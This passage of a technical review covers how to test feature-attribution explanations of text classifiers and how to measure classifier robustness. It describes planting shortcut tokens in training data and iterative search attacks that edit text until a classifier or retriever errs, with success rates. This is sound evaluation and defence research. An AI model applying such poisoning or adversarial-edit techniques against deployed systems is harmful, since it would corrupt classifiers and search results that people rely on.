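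The test also takes a lot of computation. Steps of 10% and five training runs per step require about 50 new classifiers for each explanation method and dataset. The method must explain every training text as well, which Madsen and colleagues consider infeasible for SHAP. And because the result is an average over a whole dataset, it can't show whether the explanation of a particular prediction is right.

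### Training on masked text

Including masked texts in the original training takes less computation and lets one classifier handle both intact and masked texts. Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of every training text, with the same label, that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. The classifier then learns what to predict when tokens are missing. For example, if half the reviews are positive, copies that keep only "the film" will have each label about equally often, so the classifier learns to give them a probability near 0.5.

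The extra training lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with randomly removed tokens. After this training, the choice between deletion, mask tokens and blocked attention made almost no difference.

Explanations of the new classifiers often got worse scores. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36 on BoolQ and from 0.82 to 0.75 on SNLI. Hase and colleagues think the earlier scores were too high, because it is easier to find words whose removal pushes the probability to an extreme when the altered text is unfamiliar to the classifier. That probably explains part of the drop, but the new classifiers may also depend less on any few words, because this kind of training rewards them for using whatever words remain. The experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from each effect.

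Madsen, Reddy and Chandar use a wider range of alterations. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share, from 0% to 100%, of every text in the other half. Across 16 datasets, they find no loss of accuracy on intact texts. On fully masked texts, the classifiers do about as well after this training as always choosing the most common label.

They also tested whether masked texts had become ordinary inputs for the classifier. Their test records the network's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then calculates how unusual the activations are, by comparison, on test texts with the highest-weighted words masked. Classifiers with the special training generally passed, and ordinary ones generally failed. Passing doesn't prove that there is no difference, because a statistical test can miss one. But the test addresses a gap in ROAR, which assumes without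 checking that the retrained classifier can handle masked texts.

Because the classifier had been trained on masked text, the recursive test could be run on a single classifier without retraining it. On film-review sentences, the plain gradient scored 40%, leave-one-out 171% and a beam search for the best order 187%. Scores can exceed 100% because masking only the words that support a label can push the classifier towards the opposite label, so that it does worse than with no words at all. Training on masked text does not resolve the circularity objection, however, so the high scores for leave-one-out and beam search should be treated with some caution.

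This remedy tests the classifier in use only if the developer trained it this way from the start. Training a second classifier to check an existing one's explanations has the same problem as ROAR. Training can also take up to about twice as many passes through the data, and RoBERTa-large sometimes failed to learn the artificial puzzles. The method requires a model that already has a mask token, which most large language models lack. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues avoid this problem by using Steerling-8B, a language model that learns to write by filling in masked text, so a mask means "no information at this position" from the beginning. This doesn't help a company that already uses a conventional model.

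### Fine-tuning a copy: F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, accept that the developer may not be able to change the classifier. They fine-tune a copy of it on texts with random gaps, and never remove more of a text in the test than the copy saw missing in training. If an explanation selects $s$ of the $n$ words, the test removes a random

$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)$$

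of them, where $\alpha$ is the share of the selected words to remove and $\beta$ is the limit from training. It repeats this with different random choices and records how often the copy stops giving the correct label. Because the gaps in training are random, they leak nothing about the label, and one copy can serve for every explanation method.

The limit on removal makes redundant words hard to detect. Suppose an explanation selects 40 words of a 100-word review, including "great" and "superb", either of which is enough for a positive prediction. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the test removes 10 of the 40 words in each trial. It removes both "great" and "superb" in only 6% of trials, so in the other 94% at least one remains and the prediction stays positive.

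Zheng and colleagues compared the measures by mixing increasing amounts of random noise into one explanation to make five worse versions. A good measure should rank all six by how much noise they contain. On one set of images and weights, plain removal got the order largely backwards. On a scale where −1 is the correct order and 1 the exact reverse, it scored 0.81, ROAR 0.99 and F-Fidelity −0.60. But on text, plain removal ranked the explanations almost perfectly for LSTM classifiers on film-review sentences and BoolQ, and F-Fidelity had no advantage.

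This is the best evidence that the objection matters less for text than for images. Zheng and colleagues suggest measuring how much random masking lowers a classifier's accuracy, and using plain removal if the drop is small. That is a sensible first check, but their ranking test was easy because the six explanations differed only in noise, which increased in large steps. Two real methods may differ in subtler ways, such as how much weight they give to words like "not", and a measure that reliably detects noise can still rank one of them higher for the wrong reason.

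### Filling the gaps with fluent text

Instead of making the classifier accustomed to gaps, one can avoid gaps altogether. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, replace LIME's random deletions with text from a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each input, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose 20 masks, each of which specifies the words to keep and the words to replace. Favour masks that replace words likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words.
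2. For each mask, have the language model write exactly one new text that keeps the specified words unchanged.
3. For half of the masks, instruct it to preserve the classifier's predicted label. For the other half, instruct it to push the text towards a different label.
4. Run the classifier on the 20 texts and fit a linear model, as in LIME, with more weight on texts close to the original in wording and meaning.

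Writing one text per mask is meant to isolate the effect of each word. An earlier method, LLiMe, lets the language model paraphrase freely, so the vocabulary, syntax and tone can all change at once.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, 50 from each of three datasets: film-review sentences (SST-2), hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). They checked the weights against the words people marked as reasons for the label. The score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a marked word gets a higher weight than an unmarked one, so random weights would score about 0.5.

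| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM's lead over Integrated Gradients on SST-2 is only 0.016, measured on 50 sentences. Integrated Gradients scored higher, 0.483 to 0.425, on another measure that puts more emphasis on whether the highest-weighted words are marked. With GPT-4.1 as the language model, LIME-LLM's ROC-AUC on SST-2 fell to 0.578.

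LIME's score of 0.255 is far below chance. Reversing the sign of every LIME weight would raise it to 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's 0.598. On HateXplain the same reversal would give 0.664, again above LIME-LLM. Random noise would not produce such scores. The LIME weights may have referred to the opposite label, so the large reported gains over LIME are weak evidence that fluent text is better.

Even without these doubts, the scores would show only plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues describe them as evidence of fidelity to the classifier. Restricting the test to correct predictions would not make the scores evidence of fidelity, since even the classifier that checks only for "Host" is often right.

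Fluent replacements also bring in evidence of their own. Suppose a classifier gives "a dull film about trains" a 0.9 probability of being negative, and 0.5 with "dull" masked. These are some possible results of replacing a word:

| New text | Instruction | Probability of "negative" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a tedious film about trains" | keep the label | 0.90 | 0 |
| "a delightful film about trains" | change the label | 0.05 | 0.85 |
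| "a dull film about triumph" | change the label | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The apparent importance of "dull" ranges from 0 to 0.85 depending on the instruction, although the classifier is the same. The last row is worse because the language model had to make the text more positive by changing only "trains". It put a positive word there, and the linear model would count the fall of 0.20 as evidence that "trains" supports "negative". More samples could average out some of these errors, but LIME-LLM uses only 20. A sentence of 20 distinct words has 20 weights plus an intercept, which 20 samples can't determine without a further constraint on the fit.

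Replacing words is useful for learning how the prediction would differ if the writer had chosen other words. But the result depends on the replacements, so the explanation would have to specify how the language model chooses them.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, make a related criticism of generated image patches and add that natural-looking patches may still be unfamiliar to the classifier. They keep the altered inputs and multiply each predicted probability by an "inlier score" between 0 and 1 that estimates how typical the input is. This reduces false confidence, but it can also make a probability appear to fall when it hasn't. If the probability stays at 0.9 after a removal and the inlier score is 0.2, the adjusted probability is 0.18, which makes the removed part seem vital. Using the score to give unusual samples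 less weight in a LIME fit would avoid this because it would leave the predictions unchanged.

### The remedies compared

Testers can examine the classifier in use with a form of word removal it has learned to recognise only if the developer masked words during training. If a classifier has already been trained without masking, they can either test it on unfamiliar or rewritten text, or test a substitute on familiar text.

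| Remedy | Classifier tested | What counts as absence | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal, compared with random weights | The original | A gap or token with no learned meaning for the task | Damage that depends on which words go |
| ROAR | A new one for each share of words masked | A mask token that the new classifier has learned to read | Errors in the weights with redundant words; clues that the original ignored; label leakage |
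| Recursive ROAR | A series of new ones, with new weights each time | The same | Clues that the original ignored; label leakage |
| Masked training | The one in use, if the developer trained it this way | A mask token that means "unknown word" | The method's accuracy with its similarity to the test |
| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy | Random gaps, up to a fixed share of the text | Differences between the copy and the original; redundant words |
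| LIME-LLM | The original | Other words, chosen by a language model | The loss of a word with the evidence in its replacement |
| Inlier scores | The original, with adjusted probabilities | A gap, discounted if the input looks unusual | Unfamiliarity with lack of support for the label |

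## Testing explanations against classifiers whose reasons are known

If testers already know which words a classifier relies on, they can check an explanation against those words instead of judging it by how the classifier responds to altered text. Nobody knows this for an ordinary neural network, so researchers construct cases where the words are known.

### Classifiers simple enough to read

The simplest test applies an explanation method to a transparent classifier as if it were a black box. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls this the white-box check, and Ribeiro and colleagues ran one when they introduced LIME. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on 1,600 book reviews, limiting each classifier to at most 10 words as features for any one review, and did the same with DVD reviews. They then produced explanations of up to 10 words for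 the test reviews and measured recall, the share of the words the classifier used that also appeared in the explanation. LIME's recall was above 90% for both kinds of classifier on both sets of reviews.

"Why Should I Trust You?" compares LIME with greedy removal, which deletes the words that contribute most to the predicted label, one at a time, until the label changes or 10 words are gone. Greedy removal did about as well as a gradient-based method on logistic regression, but much worse on decision trees. Suppose a tree first checks a review for "dull", then for "boring", and predicts "negative" if it finds either. If a review contains both words, deleting only one leaves the label unchanged, so greedy removal can't distinguish them from irrelevant words. LIME deletes many words at once, and the label can change in copies of the review that lack both words, so both get a weight.

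LIME's recall in this example is 100%, even though LIME also lists "boring", which the tree never checked, because recall does not penalise extra words. Recall also ignores the size and sign of the weights. A method that succeeds on a transparent classifier may still fail on the complicated ones that people need explanations for.

### Planted reasons

In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) alter training data to teach a complicated classifier a rule they chose. They pick two words at random and assign the less common label to every training review that contains both. If the trained classifier follows the rule at least 90% of the time, they explain its predictions on test reviews whose label the rule changes, and check whether the two words rank near the top of the explanations.

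On three sets of reviews, greedy removal usually ranked at or near the top for random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks. LIME and SHAP beat it on single decision trees, so the ranking from the transparent classifier did not hold for most of the others. Sippy and colleagues were surprised that greedy removal did so well, because it ignores interactions and the planted rule is an interaction. However, the rule needs both words, so deleting either one can expose it. If either word alone had satisfied the rule, LIME would probably have done better than greedy removal, because deleting one word would have left the other in place. Leave-one-out fails on "great" and "superb" for the same reason.

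When a planted rule uses an ordinary word, the classifier may learn to rely on a different word that occurs with it. If "cotton" and "candy" always occur together and the rule mentions only "cotton", the classifier may use "candy" instead, and the test will count a correct explanation as wrong. Sippy and colleagues average over several random rules so that this error affects all methods alike, and they advise using the scores only to compare methods.

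Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoid the problem by planting tokens that never occur in the original data. Their plants are shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. The procedure is as follows:

1. Copy some of the original texts, insert the planted tokens at random positions, and set each label as the shortcut dictates. Add the copies to the training data, which makes it 20% larger.
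2. Train one classifier on the enlarged data and another of the same design on the original data.
3. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The classifier trained on the enlarged data should get nearly all of them right, and the other should do no better than chance.
4. Explain the predictions of the classifier that learned the shortcut, and check whether the planted tokens have the highest weights.

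There were three types of shortcut. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the "token in context" type, a token determines the label only if a second token is also present. In the "ordered pair" type, two tokens are present and their order determines the label. The two-token types imitate a real fault. When a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews largely ignore the rest of it, and the token "3" alone is not enough to identify the rating.

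The classifiers trained on the enlarged data got at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts right, compared with 50% for the other classifiers. The table gives precision on film-review sentences. Precision is the share of the top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top one for the single-token type and the top two for the other types. Gradient × input multiplies each number in a word's gradient by the matching number in its embedding and adds the products.

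| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

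Gradient size is the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM, and roughly the reverse is true of gradient × input. Success on a single token is also weak evidence of success on pairs. On the longer IMDB reviews, gradient × input found the single token every time for the LSTM, but its precision for a token in context was 0.35. Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the table may be noise, but a gap as large as the one between 0.29 and 0.99 is unlikely to be.

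Minor settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in a word's gradient, instead of taking their overall size, lowered precision for BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative values cancel out. For a token in context, LIME scored 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token and 0.62 when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the mask token did worse because the model doesn't see it while training on the task, a problem its critics had already raised.

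The result for BERT conflicts with the deletion tests, in which the size of the gradient did much worse than LIME and Integrated Gradients for a closely related model. Part of the reason may be that the size of the gradient does not show whether a word counts for or against the predicted label. In a deletion test, a method loses points when it gives a high rank to a word that counts against the label, because removing that word raises the label's probability. The shortcut test has no such penalty, since it tests only whether a method identifies the planted tokens as important. The missing sign may not matter to a developer who is searching for shortcuts, but it does matter to someone who wants to know which words favoured the label.

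For the token in context, the accuracy check doesn't show that the classifier uses both tokens. Every text in the shortcut test set contains the second token, so a classifier that ignored it could also score 100%. Bastings and colleagues discourage this by adding one of the two tokens to some original training texts without changing the label, but a test on texts that have only the first token would show whether this worked. The precision scores are some indirect evidence that it did. Precision averaged 0.87 for Integrated Gradients on the LSTM, so both tokens took the top two places in at least 74% of texts, which would be unlikely if the classifier used only one.

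Sarpong and Commey value this design because it provides a controlled record of what the model relies on, which human annotations can't. The record covers the planted tokens, but the design gives no information about the weights of the other words.

### Texts assembled from labelled sentences

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, leave the classifier as it is and construct the text. They join two or four texts into a "mosaic", half of them from a target class and half from other classes, in random order with separator tokens in between. A good explanation for the target class should put its positive weights on the target sentences and its negative weights on the others. Let $P_t$ and $N_t$ be the total sizes of the positive and negative weights in the target sentences, with each sentence's total divided by its length, and let $P_o$ and $N_o$ be the same for the other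 sentences. The score is

$$\mathrm{TextFocus} = \frac{P_t + N_o}{P_t + N_o + P_o + N_t}.$$

(The formula in the paper leaves negative weights negative, which must be a mistake, because the score could then fall outside 0 to 1.) Weights unrelated to the labels score about 0.5.

With DistilBERT classifiers, Integrated Gradients scored 0.918 on film-review sentences, 0.830 on IMDB reviews and 0.943 on tweets labelled with one of six emotions. LIME scored 0.902, 0.852 and 0.845 on the same datasets. Four other gradient-based methods, including the plain gradient and gradient × input, scored close to 0.5 throughout. Mariotti and colleagues averaged the numbers in each word's gradient, the setting that did so badly in the shortcut test. Using the size of the gradient would not have done well either, because it is never negative and would give "dreadful" in one sentence and "superb" in another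 weights of the same sign.

The test assumes that evidence for a class lies only in the sentences with that label. This is weaker than assuming that the classifier uses sensible words. If a newsgroup classifier recognises atheist posts by the word "Host", that word is still in the atheist part of the mosaic. But the assumption fails for many reviews, because they contain evidence for both classes. Suppose the target class is "positive", and a mosaic consists of the positive sentence "a gripping story with dull dialogue" and the negative sentence "tedious and overlong". The correct weights are 0.5 for "gripping", −0.2 for "dull", −0.4 for "tedious" and −0.1 for "overlong". Then $P_t = 0.5/6$, $N_t = 0.2/6$, $N_o = 0.5/3$ and $P_o = 0$, so the correct explanation scores 0.88. An explanation that wrongly gave "dull" a weight of zero would score 1.

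Mariotti and colleagues reduce this problem by using only sentences that the classifier labels correctly on their own. This removes many confusing cases, but "a gripping story with dull dialogue" would pass the filter. The score also doesn't measure whether an explanation picks the right word within a sentence, since moving the 0.5 from "gripping" to "story" leaves the score unchanged.

Mosaics are also unlike the training texts. To check whether this matters, Mariotti and colleagues repeated one sentence several times in a mosaic and found that the order of its weights was much the same in every position. Swapping sentences of different classes also had little effect. Neither check compares a sentence's weights in a mixed mosaic with its weights when it appears alone, which would be a more direct test of whether the classifier processes the sentence as usual.

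### Edits with a known effect

A smaller intervention is to change one word and check whether the change shows up in the explanation. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*, did this inside a language model, GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the model's internal activations into a list of 32,768 numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is an internal feature, which ideally responds to one recognisable thing in the text. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the sentiment of a film-review sentence from these features, and used SHAP to weight each feature's contribution to the probe's output.

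Their minimal pairs are sentences that differ by a known edit. For a deletion, they took a sentence with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and removed that word. For an insertion, they took a sentence with no such word and appended "it was", a sentiment word and a full stop. They treated the internal features whose activation changed as the correct answer. The score is the probability that SHAP ranks a changed feature above an unchanged one, both chosen at random, so a random ranking scores 0.5.

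| Source of the weights | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, for the edited sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| SHAP, averaged over many sentences | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| The probe's own coefficients | 0.610 | 0.503 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. But their insertions and deletions also differ in size and position, which is a simpler problem. They read the features at the last token of the sentence, and an insertion adds a whole clause just before that token, whereas a deletion removes one word that may be much earlier. Running the same pairs in both directions would separate the effect of the kind of edit from the effects of its size and position.

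The score of 0.792 is also less impressive because the averaged weights reach it too, although they are the same for every sentence and so can't reflect what a particular edit did. They may score well because the features that matter for sentiment in general are also the ones that a sentiment clause tends to change. The weights for the edited sentence did better than the averaged weights on a stricter measure, the correlation with how much of the edit's effect disappears when a feature is switched off (0.536 against 0.458).

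In another experiment, with a small neural network as the probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well with each other (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but none had a correlation above 0.28 with the effect of changing the features in GPT-2. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right. However, the methods explained the probe, while Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effect on GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Some of the mismatch may arise because the probe uses features that GPT-2 does not use for this choice.

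The same design can test word weights, although the numbers for internal features do not carry over. A tester can add one sentiment word to a neutral review, keeping the sentence grammatical, and check that the probability moves. This check is essential because GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for only 70% of insertions and 77% of deletions. The test is leave-one-out in reverse, since if adding the word raises the probability by 0.3, removing it lowers the probability by 0.3. Its advantage is that both versions can be normal text, which avoids much of the trouble with out-of-distribution inputs.

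### Scrambling the model

The remaining design doesn't require a known correct explanation, only a change that should make the old explanation wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replace a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compare the explanations before and after. They also train a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its explanations with those of a normally trained network. An explanation that stays the same in either test can't describe what the network learned.

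Adebayo and colleagues scrambled varying amounts of an image classifier's network, and one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, gave almost the same pictures each time. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. The plain gradient passed the test because its pictures did change. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the object remained visible, but the signs of the feature weights changed so much that their rank correlation with the original weights fell to about zero.

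For text, the results depend heavily on how one compares the weights. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, scrambled a BERT sentiment classifier and found that Integrated Gradients' weights bore little resemblance to the originals, with a median similarity near zero. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, found much more overlap. They took the top quarter of words under each method and divided the number of words that two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. Lists chosen at random would score about 14%. These are averages over four datasets and four models:

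| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and scrambled classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The two trained classifiers differed only in the random initial values of their final layers. Scrambling these layers changed the gradient explanations no more than retraining the layers did.

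The two studies can both be right, because Zafar and colleagues ignored the signs of the gradient-based weights and Kokhlikyan and colleagues kept them. If scrambling makes "superb" count towards "negative" instead of "positive", its weight changes sign but may still be the largest in absolute value. Over many random scramblings, such reversals could bring the median similarity to zero without changing which words matter. Reporting both measures for the same classifier would be useful.

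Zafar and colleagues also scrambled only the final layers and left the pretrained network beneath them intact. Binder, Weber and colleagues point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that if the intact layers do not respond to part of the input, the layers above them cannot respond to it either. A correct explanation must give that part no weight before and after the scrambling, so some similarity between the two explanations is a sign of accuracy. Scrambling every layer removes this reason for the explanations to be similar.

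Passing the test proves little, because even an explanation made of fresh random numbers gets an excellent score, since it changes completely whenever anyone recomputes it. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation, which fails the test on images, predicts the effect of blurring parts of the image much better than three gradient methods that do well under scrambling. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images of several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. The test is best for catching specific failures, such as the near-zero weight for "hot" in "hot air balloons" that did not change when experimenters scrambled the classifier.

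Scrambling a model can test a measure of explanation quality as well as an explanation method. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 7 billion parameters and scored how well short descriptions of the internal features predicted where those features were active. The scores were similar for trained and randomised models, so a good score does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Zafar and colleagues draw a similar lesson from deletion tests, because all their methods beat deleting words in random order even on the scrambled classifier. Their result seems less worrying, because a scrambled classifier still responds to some words more than others, and a faithful explanation should find those words.

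### From planted reasons to natural ones

The main objection to all constructed cases is that real reasons are harder to find. A planted token is obvious and determines the label alone or with one other token, whereas a classifier may label a real review based on thirty words that each matter a little and are partly redundant. A method could find every planted token and still be wrong about ordinary reviews. The shortcut results support this objection, since going from one token to two changed which methods did well.

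A second difficulty is that the tester knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on misleading signals and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know about them. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions could also suggest that a model relied on a signal when it did not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more positive conclusion about some methods by measuring how far explanations differ between models trained with and without the signal. This comparison can show that the explanations contain information about the signal, but a developer with a single classifier has no model trained without the signal to compare it with.

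A constructed case is more useful for rejecting an explanation method than for approving one. When a single token decides the label and gradient × input ranks it first only 29% of the time, nobody should rely on that method to find a subtler reason in the same BERT classifier. Developers can also plant a pattern that resembles the fault they suspect. Someone worried that a classifier relies on ratings in reviews, for example, can plant a phrase of several words in their own data, train the same kind of classifier on it, and choose the method that finds the phrase most often. This tests the methods on the kind of reason they suspect, but doesn't guarantee that the chosen method will find other kinds.

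The same experiment can measure false alarms with little extra work. Bastings and colleagues already train a second classifier on the original data, which should not rely on the planted tokens. If a method also gives these tokens high weights when explaining the second classifier, even though deleting them barely changes the prediction, the method is reacting to how unusual the tokens are.

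## Measuring how well a classifier's decisions withstand changes to the text

Feature weights can be correct even when a single typo would reverse the classifier's decision. To test whether the decision is robust, we change the text in ways that should not affect the label and check whether the label stays the same. The result depends on which edits we allow, because a classifier that withstands misspellings may still change its prediction when a synonym replaces one word. Robustness is therefore relative to a set of allowed edits, written $A(x)$ for a text $x$.

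### Edits that should and should not change the label

Tongshuang Wu and the inventors of LIME published CheckList, a framework for testing language models by their behaviour, in 2020. It distinguishes invariance tests from directional tests. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should leave the predicted label the same, such as replacing "Leeds" with "York" in a hotel review. In a directional test, the change should move the prediction in a known way. Adding "The staff were rude" should not make a review more positive, and replacing "superb" with "dreadful" in a one-line review should flip the label.

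A classifier that calls every text positive passes every invariance test, so invariance tests are not enough by themselves. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes the same point about encoders, models that turn a text into a vector $E(x)$. It recommends measuring the gap between the smallest shift from a meaning-changing edit and the largest shift from a meaning-preserving one:

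$$\Delta^2(x) = \min_{x' \in G_{\text{sig}}(x)} \lVert E(x') - E(x)\rVert^2 \;-\; \max_{x' \in G_{\text{inv}}(x)} \lVert E(x') - E(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $G_{\text{sig}}$ contains edits such as negations and changed quantities, and $G_{\text{inv}}$ contains synonym substitutions and harmless typos. If an encoder gives every text the same vector, replacing a word with a synonym never changes its output, but its gap is zero.

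Sorting edits into these two groups is difficult. A dictionary may list "cheap" as a synonym of "inexpensive", but changing "the hotel felt inexpensive" to "the hotel felt cheap" can turn a neutral remark into a complaint.

### Average, worst-case and certified robustness

Average robustness is how often the label survives an edit drawn at random from $A(x)$. The edits may be typos, synonyms or back-translations, in which a program translates the text into another language and back again. With $K$ random edits $x_{i1}, \dots, x_{iK}$ of each of $N$ texts, the usual measure is

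$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y(x_{ik}) \ne \hat y(x_i)\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The flip rate requires no correct labels, only edits that should leave the label alone. If correct labels are available, one can track accuracy instead. In *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026), accuracy fell gradually as random synonyms replaced a growing share of the words, and more sharply when a language model paraphrased whole sentences.

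Worst-case robustness is whether any edit in $A(x)$ produces a wrong label. There are usually too many edits to try, so testers search for one that fails. Let $C$ be the set of texts that the classifier gets right before any edit, and let $B$ be those texts in $C$ for which the search finds a failing edit. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|B|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{|C| - |B|}{N}.$$

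If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and a search finds changes that make it mislabel 360 of those 900, the attack success rate is 40% (360/900) and the accuracy under attack is 54% (540/1,000).

Certified robustness is a proof that no edit in $A(x)$ changes the label. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier gets right and for which such a proof exists. A search can miss a failing edit, and a proof can fail even when no failing edit exists, so the true figure lies in between:

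$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

### How a search finds failing edits

Most searches follow the same outline:

1. Start from a text that the classifier labels correctly, and fix the allowed edits.
2. Generate candidates, for example by swapping letters, replacing words or rewriting a sentence.
3. Run the classifier on each candidate and score how close it comes to an error.
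4. Keep the best candidate, or the best few, and edit further.
5. Stop when the label is wrong or the budget of queries runs out.

A common score for step 3 is the highest probability of any wrong label minus the probability of the correct one, which turns positive when the classifier makes a mistake. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, use this score for multiple-choice questions. For several of their methods, a language model proposes 24 edits per round after seeing how earlier ones scored. (A search can also use feature weights to decide which words to edit first.)

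Searching finds many more failures than a single attempt. Hu and colleagues tested both on the same 465 pairs of a question and an editing method. The language model's first proposal changed 13.1% of correct decisions to wrong ones, and the full search changed 43.2%. The larger budget, the choice among candidates and the feedback together produced this gain. Searches that ended within 24 queries, or about one round, changed 29.0% of the decisions, so feedback from earlier rounds can explain only part of the gain.

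An attacker who makes more attempts is more likely to find a failure, even without feedback from the classifier. If 1% of the allowed edits to a text change the classifier's decision, the chance of finding one is about 10% with 10 random attempts, 63% with 100, and over 99% with 500. The classifier is the same in each case, so an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed.

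A small budget is especially misleading when it makes a defence look effective. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested a retriever, a model that scores how well passages match a search query. A search succeeded if its character and word edits made an irrelevant passage rank first. They attacked one retriever with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered texts to the training data:

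| Retriever | 8 partial solutions, 8 variants of each, up to 128 steps | 16 partial solutions, 16 variants of each, up to 512 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Adversarial training | 9.28% | 78.01% |

The larger search can score 131,072 candidates per passage, 16 times as many as the smaller one. With the smaller search, adversarial training seems to remove seven-eighths of the successes, but with the larger one it removes about a fifth. The training still made the retriever harder to fool, since the average number of edits rose from 63 to 263, counting each failed search as 512. When nearly every search succeeds, the average number of edits is more informative than the success rate.

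These results don't apply directly to classifiers. In one example from Tamber and colleagues, a passage about trees ranked first for a question about caffeine only after 407 small edits, which left half of it gibberish. The ranking model still failed, because gibberish should not rank first either. But a film review with 407 such edits may no longer have a sentiment to classify. A search for edits that change a classifier's decision therefore needs to allow many queries and strictly limit what each edit may do to the text.

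### Whether the edited text still has the same answer

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, measured how many apparent failures remain after a check of the edited text. Their edits targeted Jev, a commercial decision model that takes a text, a question and a set of possible answers and returns probabilities or scores without generating text. In effect, Jev is a text classifier whose labels the user supplies with each request. The tasks included sentiment, spam filtering, choosing a software tool for a request and picking the relevant passage for a query.

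The searches produced 10,093 edited candidates from 1,332 samples, where a sample is a text with a question and an answer format. Lan and colleagues then sent the same candidates to five other decision models without searching again. To check an edit, they had two outside language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answer the edited question without seeing the correct answer. An edit passed only if both got it right. The "checked" rate is the share of samples the decision model originally got right that had at least one successful edit that passed.

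| Model | Raw attack success rate | Checked attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |

Nearly half of the samples that seemed broken for Jev failed the check. Among the five models tested on Jev's edits, Bosun looks the most robust on the raw rates but the least robust on the checked rates. The search for edits targeted only Jev, so its rates are not comparable with the others'. The other five would probably do worse if the search targeted them directly.

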